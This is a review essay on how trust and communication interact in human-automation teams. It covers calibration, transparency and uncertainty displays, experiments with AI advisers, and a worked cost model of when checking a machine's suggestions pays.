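# How trust and communication shape each other in human-automation teams

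## What trust and communication mean in a human-automation team

A human-automation team consists of one or more people and an automated partner whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and the controller of a factory pump. People in such a team seldom see everything the machine does, so they judge it largely by what it displays and reports. Their judgement affects how closely they watch it, how often they question it and how much they tell it.

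Suppose an operator supervises a milk pasteurisation plant in which an automatic controller sets the speed of the feed pump. The temperature reading drops by a few degrees, but the controller's panel shows only "normal". If the controller has been reliable in her experience, she leaves it alone. If it set the flow wrong twice last week, she reads a second gauge, rings a colleague and perhaps switches to manual control, and meanwhile nobody is watching the rest of the plant. A better panel would have shown that the controller had detected the drop and was slowing the pump to compensate. She could then have judged the controller by whether the temperature recovered. The message affects her trust, her trust affects how much she checks, and what she finds affects how she interprets the next message.

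### Trust, trustworthiness and the act of relying

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The operator would not need to trust the pump if she could predict it perfectly, or if spoiled milk cost her nothing. Lee and See chose the word "attitude" deliberately. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

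The other standard definition comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This definition makes trust an intention, which is the step after an attitude. Lee and See object that an intention already mixes trust with other influences, such as workload and self-confidence. The two definitions can still be reconciled. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person compares trust with the risk they perceive in the situation and acts only if trust is greater, so one can treat Lee and See's attitude as an input to this comparison and the willingness as its result.

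The choice of definition matters for machines because Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather, they write, but does not trust it, because there is no other party. A pump controller resembles the weather in this respect, so their definition fits it less well than it fits a machine that chooses its own actions. Lee and See's definition covers both machines, which is one reason to prefer it here. Mayer and colleagues' older work is still useful for studying behaviour, because it treats monitoring as a sign that someone is declining to take a risk on the other party. They advise researchers to score monitoring in reverse, with more monitoring counting as less trusting behaviour.

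Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs, whatever anyone believes about it. The literature often blurs trustworthiness with trust. Sheridan (2019) complains in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that some papers treat trustworthiness as an objective function of the automation, while others treat it as one more subjective judgement. Mayer and colleagues do the latter, since their three factors of trustworthiness (ability, benevolence and integrity) are all things the truster perceives. Sheridan lists seven attributes and assigns five to the machine: reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, and how far it makes its intentions known. The last two are matters of communication, and there is a case for leaving them out of trustworthiness. If a clear display counts as part of trustworthiness, a controller that performs superbly behind an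 unreadable panel is partly untrustworthy. On the narrower meaning, it is a good controller that people have poor grounds to trust, and one can then ask what a better panel would do for them.

Trust is also distinct from behaviour. Many experiments record two behaviours instead of trust: reliance, which means leaving the machine alone while it reports nothing, and compliance, which means acting when it raises an alarm or gives advice. Trust tends to increase both, but so do other things. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, as Lee and See point out, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust it but leave it running because she has four other systems to watch. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment on software that planned routes for a drone. When participants could see why the planner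 wanted to change the route, compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. Presumably the explanation gave people a reason to comply that did not depend on their general opinion of the planner. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, describes equating trust with reliance or compliance as an obstacle to the field. High "trust" on such measures may mean only that people went along with the machine.

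### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the partner's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the automation's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust. If a system classifies nine radar contacts in ten correctly, an operator who expects ten overtrusts it and one who expects five undertrusts it. An average hides differences between cases, so Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely an operator's trust varies between cases where the machine is reliable and cases where it is not. They call undertrust "distrust". The National Academies committee cites evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, related to trust but not simply a low amount of it, so this report uses "undertrust" to leave that question open.

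Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name the corresponding behaviours. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Because abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, the term shifts some of the blame away from operators.

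Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust disuse, but not always. A busy person may use a machine she undertrusts. Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies committee notes conflicting findings on this point and offers a partial explanation, drawn from work by Chiou and Lee. When a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, calibration makes no difference, because the person cannot do better when the machine is wrong. It can also make sense to leave a task to a machine that does it worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. Whether relying on the machine was a mistake therefore depends on what else the operator had to do, as well as on the machine's error rate.

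### Communication in both directions

Researchers who study teams define communication as the exchange of information through verbal or nonverbal channels. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019) extend this definition to exchanges between people and machines. Gauges, alarms, explanations of recommendations, questions and chat messages therefore all count as communication.

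Visible actions also count as communication, even when nobody designed them as messages. Lyons and colleagues imagine a Pac-Man program that passes over nearby pellets and heads for a hostile ghost. Anyone watching would find this inexplicable and probably think the program less competent, whether or not the move was good. They also describe self-taught software that flew a simulated spacecraft with an odd spinning motion. Its human partner could not have explained the spinning, but it did not interfere with their cooperation. A missing signal can also cause problems. When a robot hands something to a person without first showing what it intends, the handover can stall. Silence also carries information, because an operator who hears no alarm normally concludes that nothing is wrong.

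People also communicate with the machine, through settings, commands, questions, corrections and overrides. Writing in 2019, Baker and colleagues quote Chen and Barnes's view that agents must be able to ask questions as well as answer them. At the time, many autonomous systems could not hold a natural conversation. Agents built on language models now can, so people communicate with machines much more in ordinary sentences. Sheridan suggests that a machine could build a statistical model of how far to trust a particular user, then adapt its displays or block some options accordingly. He presents no data for this concept.

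Team researchers distinguish pushing, which is sending a teammate information unasked, from pulling, which is requesting it. Human teams that push information generally perform better than those that do not, according to Lyons and colleagues, and a well-coordinated team has little need to pull.

Trust affects communication mainly through the checking and questioning that people do when they trust too little. Between people, this can become a cycle. Mayer and colleagues recount an old argument that low trust leads a supervisor to watch an employee more closely, the employee takes the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliates, and the supervisor, expecting this, keeps watching. A pump controller does not resent being watched, so this cycle has no obvious counterpart in the pasteurisation plant. Checking still takes an operator's time and attention, but it also lets her find out whether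 her low opinion of the controller was right.

### From machine operators to autonomous agents

Research on trust and research on communication developed largely separately. Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation just as it does between people. Bonnie Muir developed this idea in the 1980s using models from the psychology of personal relationships. In 1987 she recommended training users to understand the system and making its decisions easier to interpret, advice that was already partly about communication. She and Neville Moray later tested her ideas on a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later attempt to repeat the work, reports that they had predicted trust would grow first from a machine's predictability, then from its dependability and last from faith, but their results pointed to the opposite order. Their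 operators based trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that made no difference to the plant's overall performance.

Research on communication came from studies of human crews, especially in aviation. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate by Sexton and Helmreich that communication errors accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents in the two decades before 2000. That figure depends heavily on how one assigns causes, since few accidents have only one, but it helps explain why the field took crew communication so seriously. Lyons and colleagues review studies of crews and other teams, which found that better teams talked more about their plans and their assessment of the situation, and got the information they needed with fewer questions.

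The two lines of work met as machines began to take over roles that a crew member might have filled. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a pilot who treats a sophisticated autopilot as part of the plane's controls. If she were asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of her trusted wingman, she would probably recoil, although her life depends on a machine in both cases. The autopilot performs a fixed function that she can easily verify. With the drone, she has to wonder whether it will help when she needs it and whether it detects the same threats she does. Her beliefs about its intentions, which Mayer and colleagues would class under benevolence, start to matter. Lyons and colleagues note that with ordinary automation, such beliefs are really about the designer.

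An autonomous agent is an automated partner that has its own role and chooses some of its actions, rather than a device that carries out a fixed function. The boundary is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that, since machines are deterministic, the distinction depends on the observer. The National Academies committee treats autonomy as a state that changes with the situation and warns against using the word as a synonym for AI. A driver-assistance system might be close to an agent on an open road but closer to a fixed-function device in a car park.

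Researchers disagree about whether such a machine should be called a teammate. Lyons and colleagues argue that it can be one when it has a great deal of autonomy and the work is tightly shared, because people can then rely on their ordinary habits of cooperation instead of constantly checking it. In one survey they describe, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent already thought of it as a teammate. In *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman replies that people's readiness to respond socially to robots does not show that robots should be social. He argues that designs built around computers' strengths, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors, might perform better, and he quotes Groom and Nass's conclusion that "robots fail as teammates". He prefers the word "supertool". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement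 to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart imagined them as extensions of the person using them. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, add that the usual definition of human-AI teaming ascribes human characteristics to a computer. Shneiderman's worry seems right about design, since a name that implies human abilities may lead people to trust a machine too much, but trust and communication depend on each other whatever the machine is called. The more practical problem is the evidence. According to *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), Hughes and Habli looked at 53 experiments on human-AI teams and found that nearly half really studied an assistant, with one person and one machine working in sequence and the person always going first. Such experiments can test how people respond to a machine's answers, but not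 whether the machine would speak up at the right moment without being asked.

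## How the machine's messages let people trust it correctly

Operators judge a machine largely by its display, so Lee and See ask what the display should show for an operator's trust to match what the machine can do. In their account, the operator needs information about the machine's performance, process and purpose, which she takes in by analysis, analogy and feeling. Her trust can then be judged by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Most of the experiments behind this account involved pumps, cockpits and warning systems, but it is still useful for sorting the recent evidence on AI advisers.

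### Performance, process and purpose

Performance information describes what the machine does, including how reliably it has met the operator's goals. Process information describes how it works and whether its method suits the current situation. Purpose information describes why its designers built it and for what conditions. Lee and See match these to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues found in trust between people. The match is loosest for purpose, because a machine has no goodwill of its own and the operator knows its designers' intentions only if someone has told her.

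When people don't know how well automation performs, they rely on whatever other information they have. Lee and See use this to explain why Muir and Moray's operators began with faith, since they had read a description of what the automation was for but had not yet seen it run. On this view, trust develops in the order that information arrives, not in fixed stages. People may also rely on rumour. Bliss and colleagues found that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that gossip understating the false-alarm rate cancelled this effect. Pilots who knew that a display of predicted aircraft movements was only partly reliable did better, dividing their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

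Without process information, an operator sees errors but cannot tell which ones will recur. In several experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error. This makes sense, because if a controller always sets the flow 5 per cent too high, the operator can subtract 5 per cent. People will even rely on faulty automation if they learned about the fault beforehand. Operators can also lose trust in a machine that performs well if it behaves in ways they do not expect. Computerisation sometimes removes process information that people already had. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge the furnace by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from them.

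Without information about a machine's purpose, an operator does not know where its competence ends. Suppose the designers tuned a pasteurisation controller for milk, and the plant starts to run cream through it. The controller's excellent record and sound method now lead her to trust it too much. She would have known to be wary only if she had known its intended range of use.

People also infer one kind of information from another, such as a sound method from good results, or likely results from a known method. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust that rests on one is fragile. They cite a study of managers in which trust suffered especially badly when stated intentions did not match actions. A controller would presumably lose trust in the same way if its panel indicated caution while it kept increasing the flow.

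### Analysis, analogy and feeling

The same information can have different effects depending on how a person processes it. A person who processes it analytically uses the evidence to estimate an expected outcome. For example, she might reason that the controller has been right nine times in ten and that a mistake would lose one batch. Analysis is a good standard for how much to trust, but it takes attention, and studies of expert decision makers suggest that they rarely use it.

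Judging a machine by analogy takes less effort. A person puts the machine into a category and gives it the trust that the category deserves, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. A label alone can trigger this kind of trust. Nass and Moon found that people thought a television set provided better content when they believed it was a specialist set, such as one that showed only news. But because categories describe normal conditions, the assurance they give may no longer apply when something abnormal happens.

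Lee and See think that feeling matters most, and that it influences analysis more than analysis influences it. Part of their evidence comes from a neurological study that used a gambling task. Healthy people showed a change in skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept choosing badly, although their reasoning was intact. A gambling task is very different from working with a factory controller, and Lee and See claim only that emotional reactions may be critical to trust.

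People assess risk differently when they see counts, vivid images and particular instances than when they see percentages without context. A display that shows "Eight of the last 20 suggestions like this were wrong" may therefore affect an operator more than one that shows "60 per cent confidence", though the two are equivalent.

### One hundred suggestions

Suppose a machine makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. If nothing distinguishes one suggestion from another, the best a person can do is give each a 90 per cent chance of being right. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, because she trusts the ten wrong suggestions as much as the 90 right ones. Now suppose the machine marks 20 of its suggestions as unsure.

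| | Suggestions | Right | Wrong | Trust that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked unsure | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Unmarked | 80 | 78 | 2 | 97.5% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The machine is no more accurate than before, but eight of its ten errors now sit in a fifth of its output.

Whether the marks help depends on what the person can do about a marked suggestion. Suppose she is right 78 per cent of the time when she works alone. Without the marks, she should follow the machine every time and score 90. With them, she can follow the 80 unmarked suggestions, which gives 78 right answers, and use her own judgement on the other 20, which gives an expected 15.6 more, for a total of 93.6. This assumes she does as well on the marked cases as on the rest, which may be optimistic, since cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for a person. If she too is right on only 60 per cent of them,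 the marks won't raise her score unless she has some way to check those suggestions, which takes time.

The marks must also fall mainly on the suggestions that are more likely to be wrong. If the machine placed them at random, the screen would look the same, but on average 18 of the 20 marked suggestions and 72 of the 80 unmarked ones would be right. A person who expected 97.5 per cent of the unmarked suggestions to be right would trust them too much and doubt the marked ones for no reason.

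Lee and See's remaining standard is specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine (functional specificity) and keeps up with changes over time (temporal specificity). The marks help somewhat with both, because they let trust vary from one suggestion to the next. Operators' trust has some functional specificity even without help. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

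Showing people that a machine has corrected a mistake may lower their trust in whoever made it without raising their trust in the machine. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser in an online simulation. Trust in the adviser fell when the adviser missed an invalid course, but trust in an AI assistant did not rise when it visibly caught the mistake. Participants received the advice but never used the assistant themselves, so they may have had little reason to form a view of it.

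### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should show its human partner. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives her surroundings, understands what they mean and projects what will happen next. At the first level of transparency, the agent shows what it is doing and plans to do. At the second, it adds its reasoning, and at the third, what it expects to happen. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, this third level covers predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in the projections.

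For the pump controller, a first-level display might read "slowing the feed pump". A second-level display would add that the temperature has dropped and that milk pumped more slowly spends longer in the heater. A third-level display would add that the temperature should recover within two minutes, with a one-in-ten chance that it will not. The second level's reasoning is process information in Lee and See's sense, and the forecast's stated uncertainty works like the mark on a low-confidence suggestion.

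In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on people acting as operators of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each with a different level of transparency. In three of the eight missions in each block, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports, so a participant who always followed it would have been wrong in nine of the 24 missions.

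Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency. Workload and response time did not, which was surprising because earlier studies had found that transparency increased operators' effort and slowed their decisions. The kind of errors the agent made probably contributed to these results. If it erred because it had not considered something the operator knew, seeing its reasoning would have let her check it against her own information. Errors caused by a faulty sensor, for example, might have been harder to catch.

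Other experiments on the same model had mixed results on which information helps. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, reviewed several, including one in which trust rose only when the agent showed its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) found that showing the agent's reasoning raised trust and that uncertainty information did not raise it further. Stowers and colleagues (2016) found that uncertainty information made people rate the system as less usable, whereas Mercado and colleagues' participants had rated it as more usable. Two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) suggest that trust rises with transparency up to a point and that uncertainty information does not raise it further.

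Uncertainty information can work even when trust plateaus. A person who uses the marks on the 100 suggestions perfectly trusts 80 suggestions at 97.5 per cent and 20 at 60 per cent. Her average trust is still 90 per cent, as it was before the machine marked anything, so a questionnaire about her trust in the machine as a whole would show no change. To see whether uncertainty information works, researchers need to look separately at what people did when the machine was right and when it was wrong.

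Detailed messages can also add to people's workload without improving their performance. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, built a fishing game to imitate the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft's crew. The 45 players listened to spoken reports from drones and gave some of the drones spoken orders. When a drone could not drop its line, one group heard only "Error" and another heard "Error, Deployment". The group given the most detail also heard the cause, such as the drone having run out of spotted bait. This group reported a higher workload than the group that heard the shortest messages, but their fishing and their awareness of the situation were no better. Bond and colleagues suspect that players had to wait for a gap in the constant stream of long messages before they could give an order.

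With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, the contrast with Mercado and colleagues' result is plausible, since people can skim a screen at their own pace but cannot skim speech. The clearest gain in the fishing game came from letting players compose their own voice commands. They fished more accurately than players who memorised a standard set (0.57 against 0.39), perhaps because composing commands taught them how the drones interpreted orders. However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers dropped six participants over technical problems, all from the group that composed its own commands.

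### Recent tests with AI advisers

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran an experiment close to the example of the 100 suggestions. They asked 272 people to judge, from a table of facts about a person, whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four received suggestions from a statistical model that was right in 80 per cent of cases. Of these four, the first saw only the suggestions, the second also learned at the outset that the model was 80 per cent accurate, and the third saw the model's confidence in each suggestion. The fourth saw how often the model was right about similar people, a figure derived from a second model trained to predict where the first would fail. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 40 more, with feedback after each.

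The researchers also controlled how misleading the displays were. Eight of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and four of these came with suitably low confidence and four with high confidence. The last three columns below compare each group's odds of accepting a suggestion (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) with those of the group that saw only the suggestions. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

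| What people saw | Average score | Suggestion right | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Suggestions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Plus confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Plus accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The single accuracy figure made people more inclined to accept every suggestion, by about the same factor whether it was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong suggestions could be chance. It did not raise scores significantly above those for working alone. The figures for individual cases did, and both groups that saw them scored slightly above the 80 per cent that anyone could have got by copying the model. The group that saw confidence got about one more answer right in 40 than copying would have given.

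The last column shows why it was not larger. When the model was wrong but confident, people who could see its confidence had nearly three times the odds of going along with the error. Half of the errors went unmarked here, compared with two in ten in the example of the 100 suggestions. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the figure for similar people calibrates trust slightly better than plain confidence. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence group scored higher, so the experiment does not settle which to use.

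Language models add a complication, because one answer can contain many claims, some much less certain than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied how finely to display that uncertainty. The 192 participants, in four groups of 48, each received eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers that a language model had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown to one group as a single score for the whole answer, to another as a score for each step of the argument, and to the third as red shading behind individual words. Everyone could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

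Shading words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0 per cent of the time against 67.4 per cent for plain answers. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged, but people who saw them checked less. They opened links on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for plain answers, and searched the web on 24.7 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent. The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking. Both kinds of score made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy. All four groups scored between 61.7 and 65.7 per cent, and the group with no uncertainty display scored highest.

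Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk in the drop in checking, because people may treat the display as a substitute for independent evidence. The worry is fair, but people who saw step scores searched the web about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while people with plain answers showed no significant difference. They checked less, but concentrated their checks more on wrong answers, as people should when their trust has good resolution.

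Better aim did not lead to better answers, probably for two reasons. The researchers deliberately kept the scores as unreliable as those that current methods produce, and language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The questions were also hard enough that people could check and still get them wrong. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

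The word shading could mislead because it was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, and a word can be improbable merely because a synonym would have worked just as well. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, and others called it "visual noise". The phrasing of doubt also matters, according to a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. Opening an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

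### Informing and persuading

Explaining a machine's process may not help people trust it correctly. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. Suresh and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier, when people who received too much information about a model followed both its correct and incorrect advice more often.

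Later results have been mixed. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which making a model easier to interpret did not reliably raise trust, while information about outcomes did, and neither improved performance much. Villavicencio and colleagues report that when He and colleagues (2025) showed people the separate steps of a language model's work, people became more critical but had a greater mental load, and the team did no better. The shaded words fit the older pattern, since they raised agreement without making people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a warning about a common outcome, not a universal one, because the case-by-case figures in the income experiment did help people reject some errors.

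One way to tell information from persuasion is to compare how often people accept right suggestions with how often they accept wrong ones. An informative message widens the gap between the two rates, while one that only persuades raises both. Suppose the person with the 100 suggestions has no marks and accepts 70 suggestions more or less at random, so that she accepts about 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones. If the machine attaches a fluent paragraph of reasons to every suggestion, she might accept 90 per cent of both. With the marks, she could have accepted 78 of the 90 right suggestions (87 per cent) and only two of the ten wrong ones.

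Overall performance is a poor guide to the difference. Suppose again that she is right 78 per cent of the time when she relies on her own judgement. Accepting 70 suggestions gives her an expected score of 86.4, and accepting 90 gives her 88.8. She is no better at spotting errors, and her score rises only because the machine is better at the task than she is. If the machine were right 60 per cent of the time, the same fluent paragraphs would lower her score from 65.4 to 61.8. Similarly, the drone route planner's explanations doubled compliance, but this was an improvement only if the planner's changes were usually right.

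Some features make a system more persuasive without being evidence that it is accurate. Lee and See collected several examples from the 1990s and early 2000s. More realistic images made people trust and rely more on a system that pointed out possible targets, and detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a fast response, a street address and photographs of the organisation.

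A surface feature can still inform people if it varies with reliability. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) displayed several sources of information, making the more reliable ones brighter, and participants gave those sources more weight. Lee and See suggest that designers could similarly use degraded images or synthetic speech to make a system look or sound less certain when it is less certain. Brightness helped in the experiment because the dim sources really were less reliable. Making every source bright would have made the display more attractive without helping people judge the sources.

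Explanations help a person tell right suggestions from wrong ones only if the reasons given for the wrong ones look worse to her, which depends on what she already knows. An operator who knows the commander's intent can see that a plan ignores it. A lay person reading a confident argument about a medical question may have nothing to compare it with, so she may find a bad explanation as convincing as a good one.

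## How trust decides the amount of checking and asking

A person who cannot tell from a message whether the machine is right can check for herself. She has to decide whether checking is worth the time without knowing if there is a mistake, and she bases that decision largely on how much she trusts the machine.

### Less trust, more monitoring

The best-known evidence comes from Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II*, which reports two experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use the plant's automation or do the work themselves. The less an operator trusted the automation, the more she watched it. Trust also correlated strongly with use. Operators left the automation running when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they did not.

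Jieun Lee (2020), who is not the Lee of Lee and See, rebuilt the plant as a new program for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the vat. Operators set the heater by hand, but they could either set the pump themselves or switch it to automatic. The pump ran at the requested rate, ran 10 per cent faster, or varied at random around the requested rate. The display of the pump's rate was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, which made nine conditions in all. Each operator ran the plant four times in each condition and rated their trust after every run.

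Twelve students took part, and Lee dropped the data of three who let the plant crash. Across the remaining 324 runs, trust had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of time the pump spent in automatic mode and −0.48 with the number of manual pump adjustments. Statistically, trust therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in automatic use and nearly a quarter of the variation in manual adjustments. These figures may overstate how much trust guided moment-by-moment decisions. Three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode, so the correlations partly reflect fixed habits.

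Factors other than trust also affect how much people rely on automation. Lee's operators kept the pump in automatic mode for 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.67 per cent in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, and that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in their ability to do it. People who doubt the automation have little reason to take over if they doubt their own ability more.

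Lee did not measure monitoring, so support for that part of the original finding must come from other studies. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* recorded where people looked while riding in a self-driving car. Drivers who reported more trust looked at the automation less often, including when they were busy with a task other than driving. A rise in trust over the session also went with a fall in monitoring. This second result is stronger evidence because it is harder to explain by fixed differences between watchful and relaxed people.

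People are less good at focusing their monitoring where it would help most. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. The worst display failed six times as often as the best, yet participants divided their attention about equally among the three, and their success at spotting failures barely varied with reliability. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when they had more to do. The experiment suggests that people start with a single level of trust in the whole system and divide their attention accordingly.

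This seems to conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one component did not spread to an independent one. But the plant operators rated the components on a questionnaire, and it may be easier to hold separate opinions about three machines than to give each a different amount of attention while all three are running.

### Checks that miss the error

Too much trust, by contrast, leads people to check too little or too carelessly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied this with 88 engineering students who looked after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. Whenever something broke, a red alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. A student could accept the diagnosis and let the aid carry out the repair, or first verify it by clicking on the relevant tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its data for ten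 seconds. Each click was in effect a question to the system, so the researchers could count how much of the necessary information a student had asked for. The students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them always to cross-check.

The aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and it had also given half of them one at the very beginning. Among those who worked with it for the full two hours, the students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the information they needed, and the others at 92.0 per cent. The early failure also lowered trust, which recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level. The gap in checking looks small, but nine of the 44 students without an early failure (20.4 per cent) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5 per cent).

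Incomplete checking explains only some of these errors. Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had skipped something they needed to see. The other five had opened all the evidence, which contradicted the aid, but four of them seem not to have taken it in properly. Eleven errors are few, but Reichenbach and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier experiments with this simulation. Between 20 and 75 per cent of participants in those experiments followed a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those who did had looked at all the evidence. High trust can evidently weaken a check that looks complete in the log, and researchers who count clicks or glances will miss this.

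### What checking costs

Suppose a person works through a pile of similar items, such as invoices to classify, and a machine suggests an answer for each. Reading a suggestion takes *r* seconds. She checks a share *q* of the suggestions, and each check takes *c* seconds. The machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and when a check reveals an error she does the item by hand, which takes *h* seconds. Her average time per item is then

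time = *r* + *q*·*c* + *q*·*e*·*h*

The last term is small because she redoes only the items she has checked and found wrong. Suppose reading takes 20 seconds, a check takes 100 seconds, doing the work by hand takes 120 seconds, and the machine is wrong one time in ten.

| What she does | Seconds per item | Errors that slip through, per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand without the machine | 120 | 0 |
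| Accepts every suggestion | 20 | 10 |
| Checks a random quarter | 48 | 7.5 |
| Checks every suggestion | 132 | 0 |

Checking every suggestion takes 20 + 100 + 12 = 132 seconds, which is 12 seconds longer than working without the machine. Someone who trusts the machine so little that she checks all of its suggestions would do better to switch it off, even though nine in ten of them are right. With these figures, the machine saves time only if she checks fewer than about 89 per cent of its suggestions.

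Checking a random quarter of the items takes 20 + 25 + 3 = 48 seconds per item and saves a lot of time, but it misses three quarters of the errors. Which items she checks matters more than how many. If the machine marks 20 suggestions in 100 as unsure and eight of its ten errors are among them, as in the earlier example, checking only those 20 takes 49.6 seconds per item and misses two errors.

The check can also be a question to another person, in which case *c* has to include both people's time. A 50-second phone call then uses 100 seconds of the team's time, not counting the interruption to the colleague's work. This is the communication overhead of low trust, and a teammate can reduce it by sending the information before anyone asks.

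### When a check pays

The time per item leaves out what an error does once it has slipped through. Call that cost *L*, measured in seconds of work or their equivalent, and let *p* be the chance that a particular suggestion is wrong. If she accepts the suggestion, she can expect to lose *p*·*L*. If she checks it, she spends *c* for certain and has a chance *p* of spending a further *h* on putting it right. The check is the cheaper choice when *c* + *p*·*h* is less than *p*·*L*, which rearranges to

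*p*(*L* − *h*) > *c*

The *h* accounts for the work of fixing an error after a check catches it. If fixing an error takes more work than the error's harm justifies, no check is worth making, however unreliable the machine is.

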